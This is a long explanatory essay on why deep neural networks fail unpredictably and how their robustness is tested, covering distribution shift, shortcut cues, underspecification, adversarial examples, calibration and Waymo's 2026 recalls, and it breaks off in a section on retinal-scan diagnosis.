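# Why deep learning systems fail unpredictably, and how to test their robustness

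## What a deep learning component is and why testing it is expensive

A deep neural network (network for short) is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer, not a programmer, sets the weights by working through examples. This way of building software is called deep learning. Engineers use networks in self-driving cars, aircraft, medical diagnosis and industrial robots, where a wrong output can injure someone. Robustness testing checks whether the outputs stay correct when inputs or conditions change within stated limits. It borrows a good deal from ordinary software testing, but its cost comes from an unusual source, which is checking whether each output is right. Running a network on one more image costs almost nothing, but checking the answer can take an expert several minutes.

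### From labelled examples to a list of probabilities

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and another adjustable number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that squeezes it to between 0 and 1. "Deep" only means that several layers lie between input and output. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for beginners, uses a toy network that sorts pictures into dogs, bears and humans. It has 13 units, 42 weights and 10 biases. Working networks are far larger. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes four networks trained to read handwritten digits, the smallest of which had 111,514 adjustable numbers.

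Training starts from random weights, so the first outputs are nonsense. To improve them, the developers need inputs to which somebody has already attached the correct answer, the label. In the toy example a dog picture carries the label (1, 0, 0), a bear (0, 1, 0) and a human (0, 0, 1). The training program runs the network on each picture x, compares the output with the label, squares the differences and averages them over all N examples:

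error(W) = (1/N) × Σ |output(x, W) − label(x)|²

With the examples fixed, this error depends only on W, the weights and biases. Calculus gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, the gradient, and the program takes a small step the opposite way:

new W = old W − η × gradient of the error

Here η is a small number that sets the length of the step. The program repeats this until further steps bring little improvement, a method called gradient descent. Backpropagation makes the method practical. *The New Associationism* (2026) describes it as an efficient algorithm for computing the gradient for all weights at once, even in very large networks. Nobody writes down what a dog looks like. The developers also don't want an error of zero. Donner and colleagues warn that a network that perfectly fits its training examples handles new ones less well, a fault known as overfitting.

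A classifier is a network that assigns its input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As *Π-NeSy* (2025) sets it out, softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(class i) = e^(score i) / Σ e^(score j)

Scores of 4 for dog, 2 for bear and 1 for human become 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, and the product would normally act on "dog". A photograph of a kettle would also receive three percentages adding up to 100, because the formula has no option for "none of these". Nor does the formula guarantee that an answer given 84.4% has an 84.4% chance of being right. For that reason, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measures calibration, the match between stated probability and actual success rate, separately from accuracy.

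### What a held-out test measures

Before training, developers set aside part of their labelled data. Byun and colleagues describe the standard arrangement, in which developers use a validation set to choose settings and compare candidate networks during development, and a separate test set to evaluate the finished network. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly. For the dog, bear and human network, an accuracy of one third would be no better than guessing, while nine out of ten would be persuasive evidence that training had worked.

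A held-out score describes performance on inputs that resemble the held-out ones, so its meaning depends heavily on how the developers chose them. In *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026) took 4,160 photographs of 172 pieces of household and hospital waste in Bangladesh, covering 23 classes. When they split the photographs at random, 155 of the 172 objects appeared in both the training set and the test set. One design, MobileNetV3-L, scored 98.2% on that split when trained from scratch. The score is an average over classes that penalises both missed items and false alarms. When they instead kept every photograph of the test objects out of training, the same design scored 79.5%.

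Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, held up much better. The pretrained version of MobileNetV3-L scored 100% on the random split, 97.9% on unseen objects, and 83.0% on pictures from another city, Dhaka. The Dhaka figure covers only the 11 classes that both collections share, so the comparison is a little rough, but the drop is too large for that to explain. All three figures are correct, but a buyer who heard only the first would have a poor idea of what to expect in Dhaka.

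Byun and colleagues saw something similar with digits. Their four networks scored between 97.7% and 99.2% on validation images, but between 72.9% and 95.7% on a newer collection of handwritten digits. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a network later receives. Two of the networks were about a third of a percentage point apart in validation and almost ten points apart on the new digits. The four networks ranked in the same order on both sets, but the validation scores gave little indication of how much the choice of network would matter on the new digits.

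Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. A compact network that Jahan and colleagues trained from scratch put 95% of images into the correct broad group (food and plant waste, other household waste, or medical waste). But it put 85 of the 781 medical images, about one in nine, into a non-medical class. In a sorting plant, such mistakes would send syringes and used cotton wool out with the household rubbish. Mistakes also cluster on particular objects. All 11 pretrained networks misclassified the same potato peel, but it appeared in only seven photographs, so those mistakes barely affect an average over thousands of images.

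### No line of code to point to

In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. If an alarm must sound below 500 feet, the program contains a comparison with 500, which a reviewer can read and a tester can check with cases on either side. Civil aviation has built its software standard, DO-178C, around this kind of tracing. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that this cannot be done for neural networks because people cannot interpret the weights, so nobody can link a particular requirement to a particular group of them.

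Structural coverage, the share of a program that the tests have exercised, also stops being useful for a neural network. If every test of the alarm program takes place at 1,000 feet, the alarm branch never runs, and the coverage report shows the gap. In a network, every unit runs on every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage, so the figure is no evidence that the testing was thorough.

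*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes CoDANN II, an aviation study of neural networks, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". That description is fair, but the paper also treats the outputs themselves as non-deterministic, which is misleading for an ordinary classifier. Once training has ended and the weights are frozen, the same image normally gives the same answer every time, so repeating a test teaches the tester nothing new. However, a correct answer on one image doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the next, even when the two look the same to a person.

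Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that the statistical foundation of generative AI limits any assurance about its results to statements of probability. The argument applies equally to classifiers. Shaw also acknowledges that developers seldom prove ordinary software correct and mostly work until the result is good enough. But they can reason about cases they have not run. Anyone who reads the comparison with 500 knows that 499 feet and 400 feet are treated the same way. Mathematical proofs about networks exist, but Byun and colleagues note that the methods scale badly to larger ones. For most networks, the evidence comes from running inputs and checking the outputs.

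### Model failure and system failure

If a car's camera network detects a pedestrian in a frame that shows only a shadow, that wrong output on a single input is a model failure. The car may still drive on normally if its braking software requires the same detection in several frames before it acts and the network processes the next frames correctly. If the network keeps detecting a pedestrian and the car brakes hard on an empty road, it is a system failure because the whole product has behaved wrongly.

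*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), a paper on highly automated driving, makes the same distinction and also uses unnecessary braking as its example, but it calls the network's mistake an "error" and reserves "failure" for the vehicle. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) considers only whether the network's outputs cause the overall system to violate its requirements, regardless of the size of each deviation. A steering network that is only slightly off in each of many consecutive frames can still take the car off the road.

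*Mind the Gap!* (2021) calls tests on stored datasets ineffective for self-driving cars in production, because nobody can predict how small errors will build up to a crash. It compares these tests to unit tests in ordinary software, which check one part on its own, and acknowledges that they expose badly trained networks. They seem worth running, but not as a replacement for testing the vehicle.

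Hu, Guo and colleagues surveyed 90 papers in *Test Optimization in DNN Testing* and found 14 names for the task of picking out inputs that a network gets wrong. Because terminology varies this much, anyone comparing two test reports should first check what counts as a failure in each.

### Why correct answers cost more than inputs

Every test needs a way to decide whether the output is right, which testers call a test oracle. For the altitude alarm, the oracle is a line of arithmetic. For a network that classifies photographs, there is usually no such rule. Byun and colleagues note that inputs are abundant and easy to collect, but labels typically cost much more and the oracle is hard to automate. A rule that could check the network's answers could also replace the network, and then "there is no need for the DNN [deep neural network] in the first place."

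Some networks' answers can be checked without human labour, and a tester should look for a way to do this before hiring anyone. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs heavy computation. The old algorithm can still check the network's answers, though slowly. No comparable algorithm exists for most photographs of roads or scans of lungs.

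So people supply the labels. Li (2024), in *Test Input Prioritization for Deep Neural Networks*, gives three reasons why this is expensive: accurate and consistent labels require several annotators per input, test sets are large, and some labels demand specialist knowledge. Jahan and colleagues needed a hospital nurse to verify their four medical classes, even though these were familiar objects such as syringes and blister packs. For lung images, Donner and colleagues suggest using a consensus diagnosis by expert radiologists as the correct answer. Because experts can disagree, a label of this kind takes several experts' time for every image.

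Labelling is also a recurring expense. Hu and colleagues mention systems that collect new data every day, so unlabelled inputs keep accumulating while people label the earlier ones. Someone has to set a budget, and Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AdaStop* that too little testing misses failures, while too much pays for unnecessary labels.

### A worked example

For example, a company might have collected 10,000 unlabelled images from the actual use of its image classifier. The classifier might misclassify 300 of them, or 3%, without anyone at the company knowing that figure or which images it got wrong.

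Three readers separately spend two minutes each on every image, so one label takes six minutes of reader time. Labelling every image would take 1,000 hours. The company can afford 1,000 labels, which would take 100 hours.

If the tester picks 1,000 images at random, about 3% will be failures, so the readers will find about 30, though chance could easily make it 25 or 35. Around 270 failures will remain in the unlabelled pile. Finding each failure takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes, because about 970 of the 1,000 labels only confirm that the network was right. If the images were sorted with all the failures first, the same readers would find all 300 in 30 hours. Testers don't know that order, but ranking methods are designed to approximate it using what the network computes.

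All 300 are model failures. How many of them would lead to a system failure depends on the product around the classifier, so we can't determine it from the labels alone. Later sections use the same 10,000 images, 300 failures and 1,000 labels.

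## Why the failures are hard to foresee

The classifier in the worked example gets 300 of 10,000 images wrong, and the company cannot identify those 300 without paying for labels. A network's failures are unpredictable in the sense that nobody has a rule for determining, before someone labels the image, whether the answer will be right. The outputs themselves are seldom random, and anyone who has the frozen weights can compute them.

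People can't reliably predict which questions a model will get wrong by judging how easy they are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent language models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in surface details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time.

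A stricter score gives the chance that 16 answers are all right, four for each question in a family. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from n. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. A single wrong answer in 24 tries cuts it from 1 to 1/3. On this measure the five best models averaged 86%.

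Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, so some of these failures are random. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some of its six tries and wrong on others, and the other half came from questions it failed every time. A model's answers to similar questions did little to predict these failures. When one of the 12 best models made any mistakes in a family of four related questions, it usually made them on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, so one model's mistakes can be a better guide to another's than the wording of the question.

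Tasks that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of task. People did worst on logical deduction, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores don't estimate a failure rate in everyday use. They also don't show that people are more reliable overall. On the original question in each family, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try.

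### Inputs unlike the training data

Training lowers the error on the training examples and only indirectly affects the outputs for other inputs. If the training photographs are sharp, the network's outputs may depend on fine detail such as the texture of fur. Blur removes that detail, so the later layers receive numbers unlike any they received during training. This change in the inputs is called distribution shift, which the digit and waste classifiers have already illustrated.

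Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned this into a standard test called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including camera noise, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. To compare networks, they divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older design:

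corruption error = 100 × (sum of the network's error rates over the five severities) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

ResNet-50, then a standard classifier, averaged 76.7. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rate on clean images was also lower, at 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only the extra errors that corruption caused, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

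*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives plain accuracies at the highest severity. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that starts from weights learned on about 300 million photographs. ObjectNet is a separate collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings. The number in brackets is the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varies between copies.

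| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy, % | BiT accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Distortions that look mild can cause more errors than ones that look severe. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models that answer questions about pictures, using 133 distortion settings. Averaged over nine of the models, severe darkening lowered accuracy on a general set of questions by 1.6 percentage points, while mild glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. The largest drops reached 34 points and came from resizing or warping the image. Turning the picture upside down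 lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded distortions did at their highest severity.

Most mild distortions had almost no effect, so a short test can easily miss the harmful ones. The number of weights did not reliably predict robustness either. In one model family, the models with 4 billion and 30 billion weights each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 5 of the 133 settings, while the model with 8 billion did so in 7.

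### Cues that happen to predict the label

Gradient descent strengthens any pattern that lowers the training error, even one unrelated to the task. A held-out test cannot reveal the problem if the test data contains the same pattern.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both could therefore do well by identifying each image's source and giving every Mount Sinai image a higher pneumonia score.

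The images contained enough information to identify the hospital system. Another network, trained only for that task, was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images. Zech and colleagues measured the pneumonia predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave 0.861.

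The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Much of the 0.931 therefore seems to come from telling the hospitals apart. The network scored 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana. That figure is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, 0.885, is below 0.931.

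The researchers then built training sets in which only the pneumonia rates differed. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network's score at the training hospitals went up, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This controlled comparison is better evidence than the original drop, which differences in patients or equipment could also explain.

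Networks may learn misleading cues even when their training data comes from a single region. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes networks that lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. The researchers expected a dataset from one region to contain fewer misleading cues, but networks trained on it also performed well on X-rays from the same source and poorly on X-rays from elsewhere.

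Recent models have similar weaknesses. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that traces of how a camera or program produced an image can affect a model's predictions more than the image's content. Models can also use cues in the question. When Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures from a set of difficult questions with ten possible answers each, Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell from 31.5% to 24.4%, still well above the roughly 10% expected from guessing. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of wrong answers, the model missed the detail that mattered and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

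### Equal scores, different networks

A misleading cue raises the test score, so two networks trained the same way should both learn it. Underspecification is a different problem, in which the training data don't fully determine the network's behaviour and the rest depends on chance differences between training runs.

Many different settings of a network's adjustable numbers give practically the same accuracy on held-out data. Similarly, the pairs (5, 5) and (9, 1) both satisfy x + y = 10, so a test that checks only the sum cannot distinguish them, although they give very different values for x − y. The random numbers used to start training, which are fixed by a value called the seed, help determine which setting the network ends up with.

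The 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed only in their random seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on clean images, so a buyer would have considered them interchangeable. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on pixelated images, where a five-point gap between two copies would not be unusual. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a copy's scores on clean and corrupted images, so choosing the copy with the best clean-image score would not have helped a buyer get a more robust one. Any two copies disagreed on about 16% of the clean images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

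The BiT copies were more accurate throughout, but the standard deviation of their accuracy was still about twenty times as high on images with altered contrast as on clean images. More training data had raised accuracy, but the copies' results still varied on unfamiliar images.

Nobody is likely to train one of today's largest models 50 times to repeat the experiment, and the recent evidence comes from smaller ones. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, because changing the seed can shift a medical imaging model's score, developers need stronger evidence before they can call one model better than another. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) makes a similar point about financial forecasts, where many quite different functions have similar errors and the data don't rule them out. A robustness result for one trained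 network is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the same program produced both from the same data.

### Tiny changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes the network give a wrong answer. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, notes that people often cannot see the change. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy offered an explanation that requires little math beyond addition.

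Suppose that the score for one class is a weighted sum of the d pixel values in an image:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

An attacker may change each value by at most a small amount ε. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change then increases the score, and the total is

change in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε × d × (average size of a weight)

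A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the score rises by 5.9. In the earlier example, the scores were 4 for dog, 2 for bear and 1 for human. Adding 5.9 to the bear's score raises its probability from 11.4% to 97.9%.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have size 0.01, the typical total is ε × 0.01 × √d, or about 0.015, which raises the bear's probability to only 11.6%. The attack is √d times stronger than random noise, or 388 times here, so a tester who adds faint random noise to images will almost never find the problem.

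When its input changes very slightly, a real network behaves approximately like a simple sum. Backpropagation gives the direction in which to change each pixel, because it can compute how the error changes with the pixels as easily as with the weights. In their best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7% probability. After an almost invisible change, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% probability. The linear argument explains why such images are possible, but testers can't use it to tell which photographs are the easiest to attack.

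How much adversarial examples matter depends on the product. Zhao distinguishes between whether any adversarial example exists near an input and what proportion of nearby inputs fail. The first matters when somebody may attack the system. The proportion is usually more useful for accidental disturbances, and it can be tiny even where an attack succeeds.

Defences remain incomplete. The main one, adversarial training, teaches the network to respond correctly to attacks generated during training. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared a range of these methods and found that several improved accuracy under attack but made the network's uncertainty a less reliable indicator of its mistakes. With those methods, more of the network's remaining errors may come with high confidence and go unnoticed.

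### Probabilities that are too high

If a network is well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 answers to which it gives 90% probability are correct. If only 800 are, it is overconfident. A common way to measure this is to sort the answers into groups with similar stated probabilities and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |share correct in group g − average stated probability in group g|

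Here n_g is the number of answers in a group and N is the total.

Training can make a network overconfident by increasing the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Doubling the scores of 4, 2 and 1 leaves "dog" in first place but raises its probability from 84.4% to 98.0%. On a training picture of a dog, the larger scores give a smaller error, so gradient descent keeps increasing them even after the answer is right. On new pictures, larger scores also raise the probabilities the network gives to its wrong answers. Accuracy doesn't change, because the same class still comes first.

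Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks were often overconfident, and that dividing all the scores by one constant chosen on held-out data was a simple remedy. The remedy depends on new data resembling the data used to choose the constant. In the X-ray study, Zech and colleagues plotted actual pneumonia rates against predicted ones, where a slope of 1 would be ideal. A network trained at Mount Sinai and tested on NIH images had a slope of 0.047, so when the predicted risk rose by ten percentage points, the actual rate rose by about half a point. A network trained on NIH images and tested at Mount Sinai had a slope of 10.4, so differences in predicted risk were far too small. The almost thirtyfold difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals probably explains much of this.

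Networks that are equally well calibrated on familiar data can also differ in calibration on new data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on images from a fifth type.

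Chatbots can express doubt in words, but they often fail to do so when they are wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, an automated grader found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the failed cases it examined from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second grader put the figures at 26%, 10% and 6%. By either count, most of the wrong answers came without a warning. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedging in correct answers, so the figures don't show how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Confident errors are also a problem for ranking methods that send readers the least certain answers first.

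### Harmless alone, harmful together

In the dog picture, the model scores "dog" 2 points higher than "bear". Fog might reduce that lead by 1.2 points, and motion blur might do the same. With either one alone, "dog" still leads by 0.8, but with both, "bear" leads by 0.4. A tester who tried fog and blur separately would record two passes and miss the failure.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, set out what separate tests would predict if distortions acted independently. If a network is right on 90% of images under one distortion, 80% under a second and 70% under a third, it should be right on

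0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

or about half of the images under all three. The real figure can lie on either side. If every image that fails under the first distortion also fails under the second, adding the first may do no further harm, and accuracy under the pair stays near 80% instead of falling to 72%. But if one distortion brings many images close to an error and the other finishes the job, accuracy falls below the prediction. Arif and colleagues give the example of a lane detector that copes with fog and with motion blur but fails when both are present.

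Testing every combination of distortions quickly becomes impractical. Three distortions, each either absent or at one of five severities, give 216 combinations, 125 of which involve all three. Saxena and colleagues applied one distortion at a time. Testing every pair of their 42 graded distortions, with each at three severities, would add 7,749 settings per model.

The effects of combined distortions are partly predictable, however. On five image and text classification tasks, Arif and colleagues used results for single distortions and pairs to predict accuracy under three or four at once. Their estimates of average robustness were off by less than 7%, and they needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the network. Such estimates are useful for a general picture, but an average can hide a combination on which the network fails badly, and that combination may be common in some conditions, such as on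 a wet motorway at night.

### What larger models and broader data have changed

Some researchers reply that larger models and broader training data have already removed much of the problem. The table above supports them. BiT did better than ResNet-50 on every test, and its accuracy under motion blur was five times as high. Pretraining also helped the waste classifiers with objects they had not been trained on.

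Broader training data can make an old test easier without making the network better at handling unfamiliar images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web image collections already contain blur, noise and compression, so a good ImageNet-C score may only mean that the network has seen such images before. They therefore created six distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds.

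The best models matched or beat the best person on most of these distortions. This is the strongest evidence for the reply, since the models had probably never been trained on the distortions. But the comparison uses the best model for each distortion, and a product usually contains only one model. One large model was right on 99.8% of clean images but only 24.6% of images with stickers. After extra training on the same distortions it reached 67.4%, so the pictures still contained much of the information it needed. The models also made different mistakes from people. On a scale where 1 means identical mistakes and 0 means no more overlap than chance, agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4.

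Language models that accept images are improving quickly too. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 49.7% on the strict score in *Humanity's First Exam*, and its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 73.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Longer reasoning before answering helps mainly with text and symbols. It raised the strict score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

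Other vision tests have had similar results. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 questions that require a careful search of a picture, such as counting its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, against 10.6% for GPT-5.5 and 3.5% for Claude Fable 5. Both models have since had successors, so those figures are out of date, but in November *HumanSightBench* (2026) still found consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily.

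The reply is therefore right about how often models fail, at least on familiar kinds of input. It is less convincing about whether anyone can foresee the remaining failures, which take longer to find as the failure rate drops. If the company's classifier failed on 0.3% of images instead of 3%, the readers would need about 33 hours of labelling randomly chosen images to find each failure, instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes.

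## Failures on record in road transport, medicine and other sectors

When failures are that rare, a company may learn of many of them only after its product is in use. Some then enter the public record. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which publishes the report. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported four recalls between May and November 2026. Waymo owns all the cars and updates their software or restricts where and when they drive, so they did not have to go back to a garage.

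### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected possibly impassable water and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo names loss of control as the danger and mentions no injuries.

The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. The restriction was an interim remedy. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report to describe the final remedy.

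Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so a single event on one road led to the recall of all of them. By contrast, when cars are recalled for a bad batch of brake parts, often only some of them have a faulty part.

The software had detected the water, so it could have passed a test that scored only water detection. The mistake came later, perhaps in judging the water's depth or deciding how to respond. The system certainly failed, but the failure may not have begun with a wrong output from a neural network.

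### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo lists 13 events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for a closed ramp and into scheduled construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo mentions no collisions or injuries in the report.

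Waymo gives two possible explanations for the Bay Area events and says both may apply. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. A tester can look for the first problem by showing the software many pictures of cones and counting how many it misses. The second problem appears only when the cones and the other hazard are present together, so the software could pass a test on each one alone, as with fog and motion blur in the earlier example.

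Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events and again after those in the Bay Area. Between 16 and 29 June it installed new software on every vehicle that can operate without a driver, and it began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. The update was meant to correct both problems. It also made the cars slow down whenever they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which limits the danger if the other changes fail.

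More cars entered closed lanes that autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that were coned off for construction.

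California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country and, on 19 November, filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It was still working on a remedy when Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) appeared, so in the meantime it was again keeping its cars off the affected roads.

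The June update did not stop Waymo's cars from entering closed lanes. The public record doesn't show whether the update itself failed, because the November recall covers closed lanes more generally and includes a newer generation of the driving system.

Together the two recalls list 24 events, 15 of which happened on just three days. Waymo does not state whether each day's events happened at one site. If they did, shared software could explain the clustering, because cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a failure that is rare across a fleet can be almost certain at a particular junction.

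Ordinary driving is a slow way to find such a failure. Suppose all 4,488 vehicles had been on the road every day from 1 October to 9 November. The 11 incidents would then amount to

4,488 × 40 / 11 ≈ 16,300 vehicle-days per incident

At that rate, a test fleet of 100 cars would run for more than five months, on average, before an incident. The real rate per day of freeway driving must be higher, because not every car used a freeway every day. Even so, a tester would learn more from an afternoon of testing with cones on a closed track.

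### Police officers directing traffic

The second November recall also covered 4,488 vehicles. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. Claims Journal does not report whether the collision injured anyone.

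A human driver still remembers an officer's instruction to stop when a passing bus blocks the officer from view. The software also needs a way to retain the instruction, and a test in which the officer stays in full view cannot show whether it has one.

The day after the three cars entered closed lanes, another Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars zigzag slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, argues that driving is partly social behaviour, and that companies will have to solve such situations as their cars meet them. That seems too pessimistic in this case, because Hogan also explains that anyone who drives on California freeways for long enough will come across a rolling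 roadblock. A developer could have learned about them from the highway patrol and added them to its test scenarios.

### What the recall reports leave out

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank on NHTSA's form in both its flooded-road and construction-zone reports. Recall reports describe what the vehicles did but seldom show whether a learned component was at fault, or which one. A robotaxi combines neural networks with maps, ordinary code and help from remote staff, and Waymo's remedies changed several of these at once. It is therefore unclear how many of the four recalls resulted from failures of deep learning.

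The reports also omit how many closed lanes and flooded roads the cars handled correctly, so they give no failure rate. According to Waymo's own figures, reported by Rivers, its cars are involved in serious crashes 95% less often than human drivers. Even if this is exactly right, it doesn't contradict the recalls. None of the 11 closed-lane events in the autumn caused a collision, so they wouldn't appear in a count of crashes.

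Claims Journal reports that NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a more serious event, a January collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

### Medical images from new scanners and clinics

In medicine, researchers can often get closer to the cause of a failure because they have both the network and the correct answers. In *Clinically Applicable Deep Learning for Diagnosis and Referral in Retinal Disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) tested a system that analyses three-dimensional eye scans and recommends how urgently a patient needs a specialist. One network turns the scan into a map of tissue types, and a second uses that map to make the recommendation.

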